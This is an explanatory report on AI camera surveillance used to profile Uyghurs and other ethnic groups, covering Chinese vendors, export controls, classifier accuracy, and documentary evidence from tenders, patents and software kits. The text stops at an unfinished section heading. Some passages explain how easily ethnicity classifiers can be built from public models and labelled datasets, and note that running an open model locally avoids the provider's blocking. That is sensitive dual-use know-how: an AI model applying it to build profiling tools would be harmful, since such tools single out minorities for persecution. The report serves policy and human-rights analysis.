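# Controlling the international spread of AI surveillance used for ethnic profiling

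## The systems, the sellers and the points where a sale can be stopped

Ethnic profiling means singling people out for checks, tracking or suspicion because of their actual or apparent ethnicity. Police have long done it by eye. Networked cameras with artificial intelligence let them do it around the clock, across a whole city, and keep the results on file. Most of the documented sellers of such systems are Chinese, and Chinese companies supply surveillance technology of some kind to at least 150 countries, according to Associated Press' *US tech enabled China's surveillance empire*.

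Governments that object, chiefly the United States and European states, have tried blacklists, export licences and import bans, but their jurisdiction is limited. The US government can decide what an American chip company ships abroad and what American agencies buy. It has far less influence when a Chinese firm sells a Chinese camera to the police of a third country, and less still when the customer is the Chinese police.

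### Two ways to profile a group by machine

An ethnicity classifier is software that assigns an ethnic label to a face image. It is a kind of face attribute analysis, which labels a face by traits such as sex, age, glasses or ethnicity without identifying the person. Face recognition, by contrast, matches a face image to a known person's image.

Sellers often market the two together, but building a classifier is a separate and costly project, as Healy (2021) explains in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report to an unofficial tribunal on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. To detect Uyghur faces, a developer needs thousands of images collected and labelled by hand, which probably takes thousands of hours, so the function does not end up in a product by accident.

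Police can also profile an ethnic group without software that labels anyone's ethnicity. They can load members of the group onto a watchlist, a stored set of faces whose appearance on camera triggers an alert. They can crowd cameras around the group's places of worship, or connect face matching to police records that already hold the information they want. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes the experience of Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington who belongs to a Muslim minority. Outside her own police precinct in China, she normally pretended to have forgotten her identity card and acted like a rich student from the Han majority. In the summer of 2019, she scanned the card at a shopping mall checkpoint and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside. An alarm like that needs only a match between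 a face and a record, so the software doesn't have to judge ethnicity from the face.

A government can ban ethnicity classifiers by name, but that rule would leave face recognition on the market because it has ordinary police uses. A buyer could then acquire a face recognition system for crime or traffic control and later use it to target an ethnic group. Demand also exists outside China. St Petersburg in Russia plans to use ethnicity recognition on 8,000 cameras to monitor migrants, according to Biometric Update's *ethnicity recognition* news page.

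### Xinjiang and the companies

Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in north-west China, drew the world's attention to this technology. Roughly 45 per cent of its people are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, and 42 per cent are Han. After riots in 2009 and a series of violent attacks, the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign in 2014 against what it calls terrorism, separatism and extremism. From at least 2017 to 2019, authorities detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale in what the government describes as vocational training centres.

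The UN human rights office's August 2022 assessment (OHCHR, 2022) drew on Chinese laws and official data, leaked police files and 40 interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been inmates or staff of facilities in the region. It found serious human rights violations and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". China maintains that its measures are lawful counter-terrorism and that the region has had no terrorist incident since 2016.

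The office described cameras with face recognition, a dense network of checkpoints and small police stations, and a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The database flags people for conduct such as downloading Islamic material or contacting someone abroad, and the follow-up can end in detention. The office also cited reports that police systematically stopped minorities at checkpoints while others walked through "green channels". It wrote more cautiously about surveillance than about detention because much of the evidence consists of leaked documents that "appear" official. It described this system's suppliers only as "private security and technology companies". Much of the evidence identifying those companies comes from IPVM, an American publication on the surveillance industry for which Healy works, and C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that searches government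 and corporate records.

Six companies come up repeatedly. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, had about $10 billion of revenue in 2020 and is controlled by a Chinese state-owned electronics group. Dahua, the second largest, is mostly privately owned. Healy counted nearly $1 billion of its contracts in Xinjiang, more than any other supplier had on record. Uniview, another of China's three biggest camera makers, began as the Chinese video surveillance business of the American company Hewlett-Packard, which spun it off in 2011. Huawei is a telecommunications company that also sells safe city projects, which combine citywide police cameras and command systems in one package. The Associated Press puts the number of cities at more than 200. Megvii and SenseTime are best known for face recognition software, which can run on other companies' equipment.

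All six companies have some documented link to ethnicity labelling. Healy found such labelling in Hikvision and Dahua products, in a joint Huawei and Megvii test, and in patent applications from Huawei, Megvii and SenseTime. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* reports that Uniview also offers Uyghur detection. A patent application is weaker evidence than a product. The Next Web (2021) reported that when the applications came to light, Huawei and SenseTime promised to amend theirs and Megvii promised to withdraw its own.

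### One system, from chip to guard

In October 2024 the Yanqi Vocational Technical School in Xinjiang signed a contract for a "smart campus" system at 796,900 yuan, about $113,000. The school is run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs cities, farms, companies and police. The United States, the European Union and three other governments have sanctioned the Corps. *Hardwired Repression*, a C4ADS study (Kondi 2026), examined the contract paperwork.

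The school ordered 15 Hikvision face recognition terminals, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each stores up to 50,000 faces, identifies one in under a fifth of a second, and sends an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew or goes somewhere off limits. Ten ASUS desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards process the faces. Kondi describes no feature that labels anyone's ethnicity. The documents show what the school ordered, which may differ from what arrived. Although the case includes nearly every link of the chain, Kondi warns against reading a general pattern into it.

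The exporting state can control chip sales through export licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military, police or other sensitive uses. BIS can require a licence because of what the item is or who receives it, but neither power did much in this case. The graphics cards are consumer models, below the performance threshold at which controls on AI chips begin. Hikvision is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may receive items under US export rules only with a licence, but these cards were for desktop computers at a school. A catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden end use, could in principle cover a gaming card. But the exporter would have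 to know of that use, and Kondi notes how hard it is to follow a chip after its first sale. Kondi proposes mandatory checks after shipment for dual-use goods bound for organisations in regions with documented atrocities.

Cloud services are also an input, though supplying them doesn't require shipping physical goods across a border. Amazon's cloud division sells services to Hikvision and Dahua, whose camera management products run partly on them. The Associated Press found that these sales are legal under what some US lawmakers call a loophole; Amazon replied that it complies with American law. The US government could close this gap. Until it does, the remaining check is the cloud company's human rights due diligence, a process for finding, preventing and remedying harm linked to its products and business partners.

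The manufacturer and the software developer, which may be the same firm, come next. A foreign government can blacklist them, investors can sell their shares, and the firms can drop a function or refuse a customer. A blacklist's effect depends on what the firm needs from abroad. When BIS listed Hikvision, Megvii and others in October 2019, the Washington think tank CSIS published *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*. The paper predicted that the listing would affect software developers less than Hikvision, which needed specialised American parts and had already begun to stockpile them. China is the state best placed to restrict a Chinese manufacturer's exports, but Associated Press found that Chinese firms face few restrictions on whom they sell to.

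Integrators are the firms between manufacturer and customer that combine cameras, software and servers into a working system. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that Chinese police tenders usually go to these firms, which then buy the equipment. A second C4ADS study, Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), found the same arrangement in purchasing records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus do most of the buying, and the equipment is delivered by domestic distributors, above all the three largest telecommunications companies. Uniview and Hikvision remain major manufacturers despite US sanctions. Kondi concludes that measures against named manufacturers become less effective as Chinese industry grows, and recommends aiming more of them at distributors and end users.

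The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of target. The United States has barred Americans from trading shares in China Telecom and excluded the company from US government contracts. Its Xinjiang subsidiary continues to operate because it has no listed shares and no interest in American government work. Adding the subsidiary to the Entity List would at least require suppliers to get a licence before selling it American hardware.

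An ethnicity function often enters an order when the government buyer writes the specification. In China, police authorities drew up surveillance standards jointly with the sellers Uniview, Hikvision and Dahua, according to Context's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*. The buyer's own state controls the measures available at this step, which are purchasing rules and import bans.

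The United States has made heavy use of restrictions on what can be sold in its own market. Its Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment and suppliers that it judges a national security risk. AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026) reported that the commission banned new models from several Chinese makers in 2022 and announced a wider ban in June 2026. In October 2026 it blocked two devices because they contained Huawei-made chips, the first time it had blocked a device over a component, according to Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026). By December Hikvision had confirmed that it was leaving the American camera market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026). These measures protect American buyers from spying, but they don't stop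 a police force in another country from buying the same equipment to track a minority.

The operator comes last, and is the police officer or, at Yanqi, whoever receives the curfew alerts. Privacy law, courts, audits and limits on watchlists can all constrain the operator, but they are in the hands of the operator's own state. In Xinjiang, OHCHR found broad police powers with little independent oversight. A seller may keep some control through software updates, cloud accounts and maintenance, and sometimes it keeps much more. Healy describes Xinjiang contracts under which Hikvision builds, finances and then operates the system for years, in one case until 2040. Hikvision has said that it neither controls nor knows how its technology is used in Xinjiang, which is hard to reconcile with operating the system.

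### Sales, functions and use

Whether any of these measures works depends on whether one counts sales, ethnicity functions on offer, or use against a group. Sales are what a firm earns, ships or wins in contracts, and company accounts make them fairly easy to follow. Ethnicity functions on offer are the classifiers a customer can obtain, which researchers look for in product pages, developer manuals and tenders. Use against a group is what police or other operators do to people with the equipment. Evidence of use comes from witnesses, leaked files and occasional purchasing records, but it is patchy and tends to arrive years late.

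Each of the three can change without the others. In July 2022 Hikvision claimed to have stopped fitting its cameras with software that identifies minorities. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that Chinese authorities awarded a $6 million contract that December specifying Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection. The contract casts serious doubt on the claim, although a specification proves only that a buyer asked for the function. Even if Hikvision had fully kept its word, the terminals at Yanqi would work as before, because they match faces and don't need an ethnic label. When Hikvision gives up its American customers, its sales suffer but the school's system doesn't change.

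Even for sales, a before-and-after figure can mislead. Imagine two camera makers, A and B, that each sell 100,000 cameras a year to police, and a government that blacklists A. If both sell 90,000 the next year because police budgets shrank, the blacklist probably did nothing. If A grows to 105,000 while B grows to 120,000, the blacklist may have cost A 15,000 sales, though its accounts show a good year. The standard way to make this comparison is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in similar unaffected firms from the change in the affected ones:

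effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The method assumes that A would have followed B's path without the blacklist, and that the blacklist did not affect B. The second assumption is doubtful in this market. Sales could fall to 90,000 for A and rise to 110,000 for B because A's customers switched to B. The formula would then give −20,000, twice A's actual loss, even though the police would have as many cameras as before.

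In real cases, causes are also hard to separate. Fortune (2025) reported that the flow of American technology into Chinese surveillance slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions, and that Chinese firms replaced some of it. But CSIS judged at the time that China would have pursued its own supply chain whatever Washington did, so the whole change cannot be attributed to sanctions. Most of the figures such a formula would need for use against a group are missing. OHCHR sent China a formal request for specific official data on Xinjiang in March 2021 and received no formal response.

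## How a camera system sorts faces by ethnicity

An ethnicity classifier and a watchlist search start with the same two steps. First, software on the camera or on a server finds and crops each face in a video frame, and usually rotates and rescales the crop so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that describes the face. Developers train the network on many photographs per person until it produces more similar embeddings for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The embedding that a system stores for a known person is called a template.

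To assign an ethnicity, a second, much smaller program takes the embedding (in some products, the image itself) and computes a confidence score for each possible label. A face might score 0.82 for Uyghur, 0.15 for Han and 0.03 for everything else. These scores depend on the faces in the training set, and a face unlike any of those can still get a high score, so they are not reliable as probabilities. The vendor or the operator sets the threshold a score must reach for the label to apply. At a threshold of 0.80 this face gets the Uyghur label, and at 0.90 it gets none. Lowering the threshold identifies more members of the group but also mislabels more people outside it.

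The system saves the label in a database with the time, the camera's location and other attributes, such as sex or whether the person wears glasses. In China, the police standard GA/T 1400.3 covers the format of such records. An officer can search these records for every bearded man with a Uyghur label who passed a certain railway station on Tuesday, without having suspected any of them.

An alert is an additional rule that notifies someone as soon as an ethnicity label appears. In the 2018 test by Huawei and Megvii, IPVM found ethnicity listed under face attribute analysis and a "Uyghur alert" listed separately, among the software's basic functions. Deleting the alert from such a product would leave the searchable label in place.

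### Matching against a watchlist

A watchlist system compares the new embedding with the template of each person on the list and sends an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. It does not label the face by ethnicity. The targeting happens earlier, when an official decides whose faces go on the list.

The authorities introduced Sfera, a system in Moscow's metro, to let passengers pay fares by face. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents identified through Sfera for taking part in protests. Police arrested some past protesters shortly before public holidays, when no protest had begun. The targets were political, but the system would work the same way with a list of a minority's members.

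A watchlist's main limit is that it finds only people whose faces are already on file, whereas a classifier can label people who are not. That limit shrinks as the file grows, and it nearly disappears where police records hold everyone's photograph and ethnicity.

Matching a face to a stored gallery also produces errors. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tested how well software can tell whether the person in a photograph is in the gallery. With mugshot-quality pictures, the software was right between 87.8% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the face recognition network. It was less accurate on degraded images.

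A longer watchlist also produces more false alarms. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives one false match in a thousand comparisons, or fewer, as the operating range for systems that check one face against one record. A watchlist of 1,000 faces requires 1,000 comparisons for every passer-by. Even at one false match in 10,000 comparisons, roughly one passer-by in ten would set off a false alarm. Systems that check live watchlists therefore need much stricter thresholds, which make them miss more of the people on the list.

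### Why ethnicity is a poor target for a classifier

Ethnicity depends partly on descent, language, self-description and law, none of which a photograph shows directly. The developer therefore has to train the system on labels from another source, either official records, which give a legal category, or annotators, who look at a face and write down the ethnicity they think they see.

Much of the research relies on annotators. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by hand with one of four perceived ethnicities: Asian, Black, Indian or White. It isn't obvious which label a Uyghur face should get.

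Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, measured how much ethnic labels depend on who assigned them. They trained a classifier on each of four public face datasets with nominally the same categories (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian). The accuracy of the classifier trained on one dataset, BFW, was 90.3% on BFW faces held back for testing, but 64.1% on FairFace, another of the four.

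A shortage of training pictures could explain a drop like that. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these three classifiers agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different full datasets did, despite having far less data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets apply conflicting rules about who belongs in which group.

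They also collected pictures of eight ethnic groups and measured how often the four classifiers agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Koreans scored 0.96 and Icelanders 0.94, while Filipinos scored 0.47 and the Baloch, a people from western South Asia, scored 0.35. Each sample had only 27 to 49 faces, but the gaps are large. The test did not include Uyghurs, who would probably score closer to the Baloch because they come from a region where these broad categories meet. A classifier built specifically to separate Uyghur from Han faces should do better than these four, though overlapping appearance would still be a problem.

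Classifiers can also pick up cues that have little to do with ancestry. In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) sorted Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces with 75% accuracy, compared with 39% for human judges and 33% for random guessing. The features that differed between the groups included fringes, smiling and bushy eyebrows. A classifier that relies on fringes will make mistakes when fashions change or a person gets a different haircut.

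### What recent tests measured

Recent accuracy figures run from under 20% to nearly 96%, and much of that spread comes from the tests themselves.

The highest accuracy comes from *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025). They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings from 41 freely available general-purpose image models. The best combination of model and classifier put 95.8% of faces in the right one of four ethnic groups. But 76% of the faces belonged to a single group, so a program that gave everyone that label would score 76%, and several combinations scored exactly that. The paper also used annotators' votes on each face's ethnicity as the correct answers.

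A widely used classifier trained on FairFace was right about 90% of the time when sorting studio portraits into four race categories, according to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026).

More categories make the task harder. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about pictures, using about 2,000 FairFace images spread evenly over seven groups. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The best model reached 69.3% accuracy and the worst just over 23%. Two of the models labeled between 73% and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. Nearly 14 of the worst model's 23 percentage points depended on a looser crop that showed more of the background, which suggests that it was partly classifying the scene.

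*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested how well four models could pick a person's country from a picture, using a dataset with participants from seven countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.2% of the time, and three open models scored between 17.5% and 38.9%. Elobaid supplied full images rather than cropped faces, so rooms and clothes may have helped here too. The open models in these two tests are small and well behind the best of late 2026, so higher scores are possible.

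None of these four tests used street cameras or had Uyghur as a category. An earlier Chinese study sorted Tibetan, Uyghur and Zhuang faces with 90.95% average accuracy, according to *Skull ethnic classification by combining skull auxiliary image with deep learning*. But that study left out the Han majority, and a police alarm in a Chinese city mostly has to distinguish Uyghurs from Han.

The difference in accuracy between photographs and video is easier to see with sex, a simpler attribute than ethnicity. Most of the leading models that Sony and colleagues tested were about 99.9% accurate at classifying sex from photographs. On real indoor surveillance video, the system in *Deep Learning based approach to detect Customer Age, Gender and Expression* (2025) was 82.9% accurate, and it did worse when people turned away from the camera. The systems differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely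 to the video. Still, street cameras add distance, bad light, motion and odd angles, and it would be surprising if these reduced accuracy less for ethnicity than for sex.

### What 70% and 90% would mean on a street

IPVM found that draft Chinese government guidelines from 2017 required only 70% accuracy in detecting Uyghurs. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* quotes a Hikvision product page for a camera that could analyse sex, ethnicity "such as Uyghurs, Han", skin colour, glasses, masks, hats and beards, all with accuracy of at least 90%. The quoted sentence doesn't give a test set or a false alarm rate.

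The missing false alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000,000 people walk past a camera and 1,000 of them belong to the group. Suppose also that the system is right 90% of the time, for members and non-members alike. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 members. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 999,000 people, which is 99,900. The share of alerts that are correct is

correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 900 ÷ (900 + 99,900) ≈ 0.9%

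At 70% accuracy the system flags 700 members and 299,700 other people, and only about one alert in 430 is correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the group is, so the table adds a crowd with Xinjiang's share of Uyghurs, 45%.

| Members per 1,000,000 people | Accuracy | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
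| 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 299,700 | 0.2% |
| 450,000 | 90% | 405,000 | 55,000 | 88% |
| 450,000 | 70% | 315,000 | 165,000 | 66% |

Software that produces almost only false alarms in an eastern Chinese city would mostly be right in Xinjiang. Its alarms would be of little use there, though, because it would flag nearly half the people on the street.

A program can also have high accuracy and still find no one it is looking for. In the first crowd, a program that never labelled anyone Uyghur would be 99.9% accurate. If a system caught 900 of the Uyghurs in that crowd, it could wrongly flag only 900 of the 999,000 other people, or fewer than one in a thousand, for half of its alerts to be correct. The advertised 90% figure doesn't guarantee an error rate that low.

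### Why errors don't make the system harmless

Police can do a lot with a detector this bad, so it is still worth controlling.

If officers act on false alerts, they will stop or check tens of thousands of people because a program misread their faces. Khan and Fu found that their classifiers disagreed about certain individuals in picture after picture, so a system would tend to flag the same people wrongly again and again.

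Police can also use the classifier as a first filter. At 90% accuracy, it cuts a million passers-by to about 100,000 and keeps nine-tenths of the group. Officers can then check those faces against identity records, which removes many of the false alerts without stopping anyone. Taking the majority verdict from five cameras that each see the same person would raise accuracy from 90% to about 99% if the errors were independent. They aren't, for the reason just given, so the real gain would be smaller.

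Some authorities may not care much about precision. Sania and colleagues describe how Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform draws on cameras with Uyghur detection, medical, utility and location data, and records of second-hand cars. Yet investigations of the platform found that simple rules, rather than sophisticated prediction, determined whom to detain. Better face software would not have fixed those rules. If the purpose is to single out an ethnic group, correct alerts also do harm, and a perfect classifier would identify members of that group more thoroughly.

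### Removing a function and removing a capability

Sony and colleagues' result matters for control mainly because it took so little work. They built each classifier on top of a model that anyone can download and trained it on ten pictures each of 400 people. Healy's estimate of thousands of hours may still hold for a company that starts without labels and wants to handle street video, but a police force with identity photographs and ethnicity on file already has the labels.

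Suitable training data is also public, because researchers publish faces with race labels so that others can check recognition systems for bias. The same labels can be used to train a classifier. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), for example, used the FairFace dataset to train a small add-on that predicts one of seven races from face templates. Withdrawing such datasets would make bias harder to find, and copies would stay in circulation. The know-how is not confined to China either. *Iraqi Kurd or Arab Male Authenticity Detection Based on Facial Feature* is about telling Kurdish men from Arab men.

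Vision-language models make sorting even easier, since the user only has to type a question. The company that runs a hosted model can block such questions, but in Elobaid's test refusals occurred only in audio tasks, so Gemini named a country for every face. If the buyer runs an open model on its own computer, no company can block the questions. These models are probably too slow and costly to run on every face in a city's video, but a police analyst could use one on a few thousand saved pictures.

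A function is something the product offers, such as an ethnicity field or an alarm setting, while a capability is what the buyer could get the installed equipment to do with modest extra work. Hikvision told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that it had removed its recognition function through a firmware update, but IPVM pointed out that the company gave no proof. Even if the function was removed, whoever controls the software on those cameras or the servers behind them could add a similar one later.

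A vendor can't fully remove ethnicity from the face templates themselves. Öztürk and colleagues tried this and explained why it can't fully work. The network never learned to predict ethnicity, but its embeddings still contain that information. Suppose a template *R* is good enough to determine a person's identity, *Y* = *f*(*R*), and each person has one recorded ethnicity, *C* = *g*(*Y*). Then *C* = *g*(*f*(*R*)), so the template also determines ethnicity. A vendor can reduce this leakage only by making the templates worse at identifying people.

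Experiments on sex show that hiding a trait makes a face recognition system worse at recognising people. The best new method brought predictions of sex close to chance, but the system then recognised only 82.4% of genuine matches at a strict setting, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Few police forces would choose to buy a system that misses so many matches.

In the same experiments, a simple test program scored 48% at predicting sex from the templates, about the level of chance, after one standard technique for removing that information. A more flexible program scored 96%, as high as before the removal. An inspector who checked a vendor's promise with only the simple program would have wrongly certified that the information was gone.

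The rest of a surveillance system is much harder to replace than the classifier. In their joint test, Huawei provided the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform, while Megvii provided the face recognition software. IPVM notes that it ran on Nvidia chips. A buyer who loses the software supplier can look for another or adapt an open model. Replacing thousands of cameras and connecting them to a command centre takes money and time. A national identity database takes a state years to build and can't be replaced by a download. Foreign governments have less control over this database than over any other part of the system, because the buyer's own state owns it.

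A rule against ethnicity classifiers can still keep the function out of catalogues and tenders, and away from buyers who have neither programmers nor a capable integrator. But a police force with a working camera network and its own technical staff could still sort faces by ethnicity, only less conveniently. To take away that capability, a government would have to withhold the cameras and servers or cut their link to identity records, which would also stop police from using them to look for a missing child or a stolen car. Anyone drafting an export licence for facial recognition has to choose between the narrow rule and these broader controls when defining the term.

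## Ethnicity detection in Chinese police surveillance

Chinese companies have written software that labels a face as Uyghur, and Chinese police have asked for such software in public tenders. The companies' and buyers' own documents establish both. It is much harder to establish how often police have run the software on people.

Most of the evidence on ethnicity classifiers shows only that a company offered one, as a product page does, or that somebody wanted to buy one, as a tender does. Such documents don't show that a police force bought a classifier or ran it on real people.

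### How a police requirement becomes a product feature

In 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, drafted a standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. Healy reports that the draft included the line "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" under "face attribute recognition". IPVM found the draft but never found a final version.

The police did adopt GA/T 1400.3-2017, the broader standard for camera records, that year. It has fields for ethnicity and skin colour. Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* quotes IPVM's caveat that these police standards refer to China's 56 official ethnic groups and don't mention Uyghurs. The standard alone is weak evidence of a face classifier, because a clerk could fill in the ethnicity field from an identity card. Greg Walton, who studies Chinese police databases, told Context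 that many already have such fields but that police don't always fill them in.

A 2020 standard for camera networks in Shenzhen's industrial parks is stronger evidence. It includes a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to an ethnic group. Such a score would be unnecessary if ethnicity were copied from an identity card, so the drafters must have had in mind software that estimates ethnicity.

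Companies helped write these rules. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* names Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision as co-authors of GA/T 1400.3. It also names Yitu, a face recognition company, as co-author of a 2020 standard that sorts skin into white, black, yellow, brown and other. Dahua told Context that it had no part in "the database section of the document that mentions ethnic groups", a narrower denial than saying it had no part in the document at all. Hikvision replied that it respects human rights and doesn't oversee the operation of its products. Uniview didn't reply.

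The ethnicity field is officially only a recommendation, but a buyer can make it binding by citing the standard in a tender, without mentioning ethnicity. The buyer for a small "smart" housing project in Beijing did this in November 2020. A bid that misses a requirement risks rejection, so integrators that want the contract look for equipment that meets it, and manufacturers that want their orders build the function. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said in BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* that any company selling video surveillance to Chinese police has to meet their requirements, which include detecting ethnicity.

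Dahua's code fits this account. IPVM found that a software kit on Dahua's website listed "Ethnicity Recognition", with the options Uyghur and non-Uyghur, under "Face Attribute Recognition". The wording is almost identical to the line in the ministry's draft.

### Tenders outside and inside Xinjiang

In November 2019 IPVM listed 12 government projects outside Xinjiang that required Uyghur recognition. They date from January 2018 to October 2019 and span eleven provinces and province-level cities, from Gansu in the north-west to Fujian on the south-east coast. Most of the buyers were police departments, but they also included an armed police unit in Qingdao and a court in the southern city of Yulin, which wanted a system that could tell Uyghurs from Han. A housing estate upgrade in Suqian, in eastern China, required a system that could "Analyze the age, ethnicity, gender, whether you wear glasses,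 or Uyghurs".

These tenders are good evidence that the buyers wanted ethnicity detection, because they wrote them for their own use, with no foreign audience in mind. The tenders do little to show that the buyers received it, since IPVM could not tell who supplied the software, and a contractor may have delivered a system without this feature.

In Xinjiang, the large contracts that Healy describes target Uyghurs mainly through camera placement. Hikvision's $46 million project in Moyu County required face recognition cameras at the entrances of all 967 mosques. The project also included about 35,000 cameras and a surveillance system for a detention camp, according to Healy's *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses* (2022). In Yarkant County, which has 850,000 residents, Dahua won a $686 million contract, or about $807 per resident, to build and run a surveillance network and police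 stations for nine years. Healy's accounts of these two projects don't mention software that labels people as Uyghur, which would add little at the door of a mosque in a mostly Uyghur county.

Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group, so police can also identify Uyghurs without software that detects ethnicity. In Hangzhou, police put out a tender for an "anti-terrorism" system that treats Uyghur university students as "people of concern". According to IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project*, the system had to calculate a terrorism risk index for every member of each group of concern and alert police to "abnormal behaviors", such as gathering at religious sites or unusual use of a VPN, software that can bypass internet censorship.

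### What the companies built

In November 2019 IPVM found a camera on Hikvision's Chinese website that was described as able to analyse a person's ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han". Google had first indexed the page that April, the month The New York Times reported that Hikvision had begun phasing out minority recognition in 2018. Hikvision deleted the page after IPVM asked about it and declined to comment. The page proves that Hikvision advertised the function, but not that anyone bought the camera or that it worked. IPVM looked for other Chinese cameras whose descriptions explicitly mentioned Uyghurs and found none. But Healy's 2022 paper describes a page for a Hikvision data server, first posted in 2020, that lists a field for whether a person belongs to a minority (yes, no or unknown).

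Huawei and Megvii went beyond advertising ethnicity detection and tested it. Their report, dated 8 January 2018, records that Megvii's software passed a test of its "Uyghur alert" on Huawei's equipment. IPVM found the report, marked confidential, on Huawei's European website and published it with The Washington Post in December 2020. Huawei deleted the report and said this was "simply a test" without "real-world application". Megvii said it does not design its products to label ethnic groups, and would not discuss the report on the record.

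The report doesn't mention any place where police used the software. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition package, with a note that the two companies had tested it together, but the version that customers received may not have included the alert. A few days later The Washington Post, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that Huawei had built several products promoted as able to identify ethnicity. By then Huawei was calling the language of the test report "completely unacceptable".

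Dahua's documents are the most closely tied to police work. After IPVM found the Uyghur option in Dahua's software kit in November 2020, the company denied selling such a function. Three months later, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times published documents about Heart of City, Dahua's software for running a city's police surveillance. In two of them, from December 2019 and March 2020, Dahua promises police "real-time Uyghur warnings".

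Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* cites an internal report from March 2019 in which a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" passed its test. A camera can't see where someone is registered to live, so this warning presumably combined a face label with residence records. Another category, "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations", also depends on something a camera can't see. Despite the article's headline, the documents show only that Dahua built the warnings for police and tested at least one of them, not that a police station ever received one.

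Dahua didn't respond to either publication. Its American website said that it "has not and never will develop solutions targeting any specific ethnic group", as quoted in The Standard's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'*. That statement is very hard to reconcile with a warning that has "Uyghur" in its name. IPVM also reported that Dahua marketed products as able to find facial attributes of people from Xinjiang and Tibet, according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*.

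Uniview's function also came to light through a software development kit, which lets a customer's programmers use a camera's features. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* describes a kit with an ethnicity code that listed only Uyghurs. Uniview later deleted it and did not respond to requests for comment. Its sister company Bresee, which makes face recognition software, published an explainer in which the ethnicity field covers Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han. Tiandy, another large camera maker, had a kit dated July 2020 with four results for race: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". Such code is stronger evidence than a brochure because customers can build on it, but it doesn't show whether any of them did.

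The patent applications are the weakest evidence, because companies routinely list uses in a patent that they never build. Ethnicity was also incidental to at least two of these inventions. Huawei's application was for recognising pedestrians in different body postures, and Megvii's was for correcting mislabelled faces in a database. IPVM found all three applications and shared them with BBC News, which published the companies' replies in January 2021.

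| Applicant | Filed | Mention of ethnicity | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | July 2018 | Lists race as an attribute, with Han and Uyghur as values | The reference "should never have become part of the application" |
| Megvii | June 2019 | Sorts faces into Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown | The wording is "open to misunderstanding"; Megvii has never developed ethnic labelling |
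| SenseTime | July 2019 | Gives the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur with sunglasses and a beard | The references are "regrettable" and predate its AI ethics code |

Megvii's reply conflicts with the 2018 test, in which its software passed both the Uyghur alert and the check for ethnicity labels.

### Evidence of systems in operation

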